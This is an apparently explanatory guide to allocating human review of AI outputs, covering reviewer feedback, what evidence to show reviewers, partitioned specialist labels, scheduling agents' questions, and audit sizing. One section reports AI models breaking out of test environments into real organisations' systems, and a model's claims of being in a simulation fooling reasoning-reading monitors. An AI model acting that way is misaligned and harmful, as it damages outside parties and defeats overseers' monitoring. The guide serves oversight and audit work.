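Feedback may help reviewers. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second half, after the researchers had shown them how well their earlier solutions did. Practice could account for some of the improvement. The invented developer can give similar feedback by adding replies with planted faults to the pharmacists' queue. At five minutes a reply, 30 hours of medical review a week covers 360 replies. If 18 of those have planted faults, the developer gets about 78 tests a month, enough to notice if the pharmacists' catch rate falls from 90% to 75%.

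Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI also weakens the skills reviewers need. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't test these remedies, but both are easy to try. For example, the pharmacists could spend part of each week answering medical questions themselves.

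### When hurried review is worse than none

Suppose a medical reply has a 4% chance of a fault. At the developer's prices, passing it automatically costs $80 on average and blocking it costs about $38. Sending it to a pharmacist who takes five minutes and is wrong about one reply in ten costs $34, including the review and the average cost of passing faulty replies and blocking good ones.

Now suppose the queue doubles and the pharmacist spends half as long on each reply. The review costs $11 instead of $22, but if the pharmacist now catches only 60% of faults, the total cost rises to $47, and the developer would do better to block the reply without a review. When there are more doubtful medical replies than the pharmacists can read properly, the developer should let them keep their pace and block the replies they can't get to. On the support task, where a blocked reply costs more than a bad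 one, it should let the unread replies through.

### What to show the reviewer

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how to combine human and AI judgments. They had an AI system and paid raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of judgments that agreed as a measure of its confidence. When that share was 62% or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of several people.

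| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they did better on the 280 doubtful sentences. They were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, a difference of about 30 correct verdicts.

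The people were also about nine points less accurate on the doubtful sentences than on the whole set. A developer that tests its reviewers on ordinary items will therefore overestimate their accuracy on the doubtful ones it sends them. Reviewers who see only difficult cases may also lose their sense of what an ordinary good reply looks like, so it makes sense to add some randomly chosen replies to their queue.

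The researchers also tried nine ways of helping the raters with the doubtful sentences. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and its reasoning showed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They were right on up to 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71% without help, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had judged incorrectly. Overall, they were no more accurate than unaided raters.

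Showing only the search results and quotations worked better. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong. For the ibuprofen reply, the pharmacist should therefore see the relevant page of a drug reference but not the judge's verdict, at least until they have recorded their own.

In a later round, the raters had more practice, and a single rater was right 82.7% of the time without help. The evidence no longer made them more accurate, and the full version, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the help to the reviewers' skill. The invented developer could do this by giving half of its pharmacists the evidence for a week every few months and comparing how many planted faults each half catches.

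### Specialists who only rule answers out

Sometimes no reviewer knows enough to judge the whole answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking specialists only about their own field. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

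The method needs questions with a fixed set of K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether their answer is the right one. A yes gives the developer the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. Let q be the share of the "no" cases in which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The model's accuracy is then

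A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist ruled out. If the model chose a ruled-out option 5% of the time, it was probably wrong about 15% of the time and right about 85% of the time.

A "no" contains less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of one full label, it needs

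1 + (K − 2) / A

of these partial labels. That is about 3.4 in the example, so the method saves money if a specialist's yes or no costs less than about 30% of a full diagnosis. With 16 options and a model that is right only 20% of the time, the developer would need 71.

In a test on sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, Yin and colleagues combined full and partial labels and reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73 points. Matching that precision with full labels alone would have taken about 73% more of them. But they generated the specialists' replies from the answer key, so the test assumes that specialists never make mistakes and that their fields don't overlap.

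The method doesn't suit the ibuprofen reply, because a specialist in back pain and one in blood pressure could each approve the part they know without checking how the two medicines interact. The method would work better for finding the source of a bug in a large program, where the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

### When several agents need the same person

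The plan so far covers finished outputs, which can usually wait in a queue. An AI agent in the middle of a job may need an answer before it can continue, and while a person is answering it, other agents that need the same person have to wait.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents and one person they can ask for help. Each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records for that information, ask the person, or do other parts of its job. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

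Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each question separately, based on how urgent its task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone, always gives the best order when a person starts with the highest score. In their example, three agents have nothing else to do. Each period of waiting adds a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search finds the answer 75% of the time for A, 10% for B and never for C.

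| Tasks waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer the urgent task, A, because delaying B does little harm. Once C is waiting too, answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. The person should then answer B while the AI working on A searches, because that AI will probably find the answer itself and leave the person free for C. Adding C reverses the order of A and B, although neither task has changed.

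The researchers' solution is to put a price on sharing the person. For every pair of tasks, they calculate the cost of handling both with one person and subtract the cost if each task had a person of its own. In the simplest case, neither agent can find its answer or do other work, and the price is

min(w_i, w_j) / a

where w is the cost of each period of waiting and a is the chance that the person is available in a given period. If the waiting costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the price is 2. To estimate the future cost of a whole set of tasks, the method adds up what each task would cost alone and the prices of all the pairs. It then picks the actions with the lowest cost now plus estimated cost later.

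On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, this policy cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible one. It cost 18.2% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 30.6% less than asking in random order, and 28.7% less than having every agent search once before asking.

Most of these savings don't depend on the prices for pairs. A version that ignored those prices, but otherwise weighed searching against asking in the same way, cost only 1.24% more than the best policy. With a few agents, deciding sensibly when each one should search matters most. The prices matter more as the number of agents grows, and using them reduced costs by 12.1% with 48 tasks.

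The researchers also used the method with real language-model agents choosing suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, it saved 11.2% compared with ignoring the pair prices, although the results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. It saved nothing when the person was always available and searching was expensive.

Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. The invented developer's coding agent could ask how a feature should behave, then write unrelated code while it waits for the answer. The developer therefore shouldn't judge its agents by how few questions they ask. Wang and colleagues assume in their model that the person's answers are always correct, which is optimistic for someone with a long queue.

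### The tasks nobody checks

Sending reviewers to the tasks with known errors makes it hard to notice errors in other tasks, because a task without fresh labels provides no evidence that it needs them. If the invented developer stops reviewing support replies after the judge's good pilot, its error-cost table will still show a loss of $20,000 a month six months later, even if the true loss is $200,000.

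Anthropic found serious problems in its own records only after another company's incident prompted it to look. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

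The review was also incomplete. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and identified a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

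Anthropic found the fourth incident by correcting its list of runs, before it began the much larger search. A random audit of the original 141,006 runs would have missed that incident too, because it wasn't on the list. The invented developer should draw its audits from a complete record of outputs, and check the number of outputs in that record against a separate count, such as the one it uses for billing.

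Random audits are also a poor way to find something this rare. The four incidents involved seven runs. People would have had to read about 168 million of the 481 million transcripts, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those runs. Only an automatic search can cover that many. People can then audit what the search didn't flag, but by the 3/n rule, finding no serious cases in 300 transcripts would rule out only rates above 1%, which would still allow up to about 4.7 million serious cases.

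An agent's explanation can anchor AI reviewers too. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents and found that those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed one incident. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which persuaded these monitors that no real harm was taking place. People who audit an agent's work should therefore look at what it did before they read its explanation.

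Companies may also have a reason not to look for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it.

### How large an audit, and how often

The size of a random audit should depend on how much damage a new fault would do before a reviewer saw it.

Let V be the number of outputs a week, m the number that people audit, and L the cost of one faulty output. On average, a new fault affects V / m outputs before an auditor sees one of them. This is true whether the fault is common or rare, because a common fault does damage faster but also appears in the audit sooner. The average loss before the audit finds it is therefore V × L / m. If new faults appear f times a week and a label costs c, the audit and the losses together cost

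c × m + f × V × L / m

a week. This is lowest when

m = √(f × V × L / c)

Suppose each task develops one new fault a year that nobody would otherwise notice, and a programmer's review costs $15. The formula gives about 200 medical replies a week, 70 support replies, 35 programs and 13 new-language replies. The developer raises the number of new-language replies to 25 to have a good chance of seeing, within four weeks, a fault that affects 3% of them.

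| | Medical | Support | Code | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a week | 23,000 | 115,000 | 9,200 | 4,600 |
| Outputs audited a week | 200 | 70 | 35 | 25 |
| Price of the audit a week | $4,400 | $70 | $525 | $38 |
| Faulty outputs before the audit sees one | 115 | 1,650 | 260 | 185 |
| Average loss by then | $231,000 | $3,300 | $26,000 | $550 |

The audits cost about $5,000 a week, in addition to the 60 hours of review in the developer's plan. Most of the money pays for pharmacists. If the developer can't afford it, halving the medical audit would save $2,200 a week but double the average loss from each new fault. For support, the formula probably gives a larger audit than the developer needs, since customers would report many of the faults themselves.

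The developer should run the audits every week, not once a quarter. Suppose a new fault affects 0.5% of medical replies and costs $231,000 a week. With 200 audited replies a week, a pharmacist will see an example after about a week on average. A single audit of 2,600 replies at the end of each quarter would almost certainly find the fault too, but by then it would have lasted six and a half weeks on average and cost $1.5 million.

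As in the pilot, auditors shouldn't see the judge's verdict or know which replies in their queue come from the audit. If a pharmacist finds a dangerous medical reply that the judge passed, the developer should act on that one case. There are probably about 115 others like it, and staff can search the records for the same omission.

### Signs that a task should move

The developer can revise its plan every quarter, but some changes shouldn't wait that long. The table lists signs that a task needs more or less human review.

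| Sign | Effect on the task's share | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new judge | Up until the developer has tested it | Label a new pilot sample |
| New kinds of users or questions | Up | Label a sample of the new requests separately |
| More outputs | Up | Recalculate the cost of errors |
| New policy or medical guidance | Up | Correct the judge's instructions and the old labels that no longer hold |
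| More complaints | Up | Look for the same fault in replies nobody complained about |
| Failed audit | Up | Look for a common cause |
| Model can now take actions by itself | Up | Raise the price of an error |
| New automatic check | Down | Measure how many faults it catches |
| Several quarters of clean audits | Down, but keep the audit | Check that reviewers still catch planted faults |

A fall in complaints isn't a good reason to move a task down. Users may have stopped complaining because nobody replied, or because the model's mistakes have become harder to notice.

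The developer should decide in advance what counts as a failed audit, or it will be tempted to explain away bad results. On the support task, the judge misses a fault in about 1% of replies, so a weekly audit of 70 replies should find fewer than one missed fault on average. If that rate hasn't changed, four or more in a week would happen about 0.6% of the time, or less than once in three years. Eight or more in four weeks is about as unlikely, and that limit will catch smaller increases in the rate. On the medical task, waiting for a pattern would risk too much harm.

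Reviewers' results can also change the estimated value of an hour of review. If pharmacists catch fewer planted faults, the developer should reduce the number of replies they read in a session or hire more pharmacists, rather than give the same tired people more hours.

### One quarterly revision

The invented developer started the quarter with 30 hours a week for medical answers, 20 for code, 10 for the new language and none for support beyond the audit. Thirteen weeks later, it has the following evidence:

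- **Medical:** Pharmacists audited 2,600 replies and found five that the judge had wrongly passed, or 0.19%. The developer had guessed 0.2%, so it leaves its estimates unchanged.
- **Code:** The developer added an automatic security scanner. The audit found three false passes in 455 programs, about half the rate in the pilot. Three is too few to confirm the improvement, but the scanner also caught two of the four flaws that the judge had missed in the pilot. The developer halves its estimate of what each hour of review saves.
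- **New language:** The number of replies has tripled to 60,000 a month, with no clear change in the error rate. The reviewers spend their time finding and correcting faults in the judge, so each hour now protects three times as many replies.
- **Support:** The company shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14 near the end of the quarter. In the four weeks since then, the audit found 11 false passes in 280 replies, which is over the limit of eight.

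The 11 support replies that the judge wrongly passed explain the failed audit. In eight of them, the model promised the old refund period and the judge accepted it. This mistake costs about $6,600 a week. Correcting one line of the judge's instructions should fix it, and the other three false passes are about what the developer would expect, so the developer doesn't need to multiply its estimate for support by four, which would move ten hours of review there. It changes the instructions immediately and has people label 300 new replies to check that the change worked.

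If it did, support goes back to its old estimates. The table gives the new estimates of how much each block of ten hours saves per week.

| | Medical | Code | New language | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten hours | $9,000 | $2,500 | $9,000 | $800 |
| Second ten hours | $6,000 | $1,250 | $3,600 | $300 |
| Third ten hours | $4,000 | $750 | $1,500 | $100 |
| Fourth ten hours | $2,000 | $400 | $600 | $50 |

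Three of the six most valuable blocks are now for medical answers, two are for the new language and one is for code. The developer moves ten hours a week from code to the new language, which saves an extra $2,350 a week.

This change doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Even if the scanner had made no difference, the second block of code review would be worth $2,500, less than the $3,600 for the new language. If the new-language reviewers corrected replies one at a time instead of improving the judge, their second block would still save more than the same hours spent on code. It would be worth about $3,000, because there would be more replies like the ones they already review.
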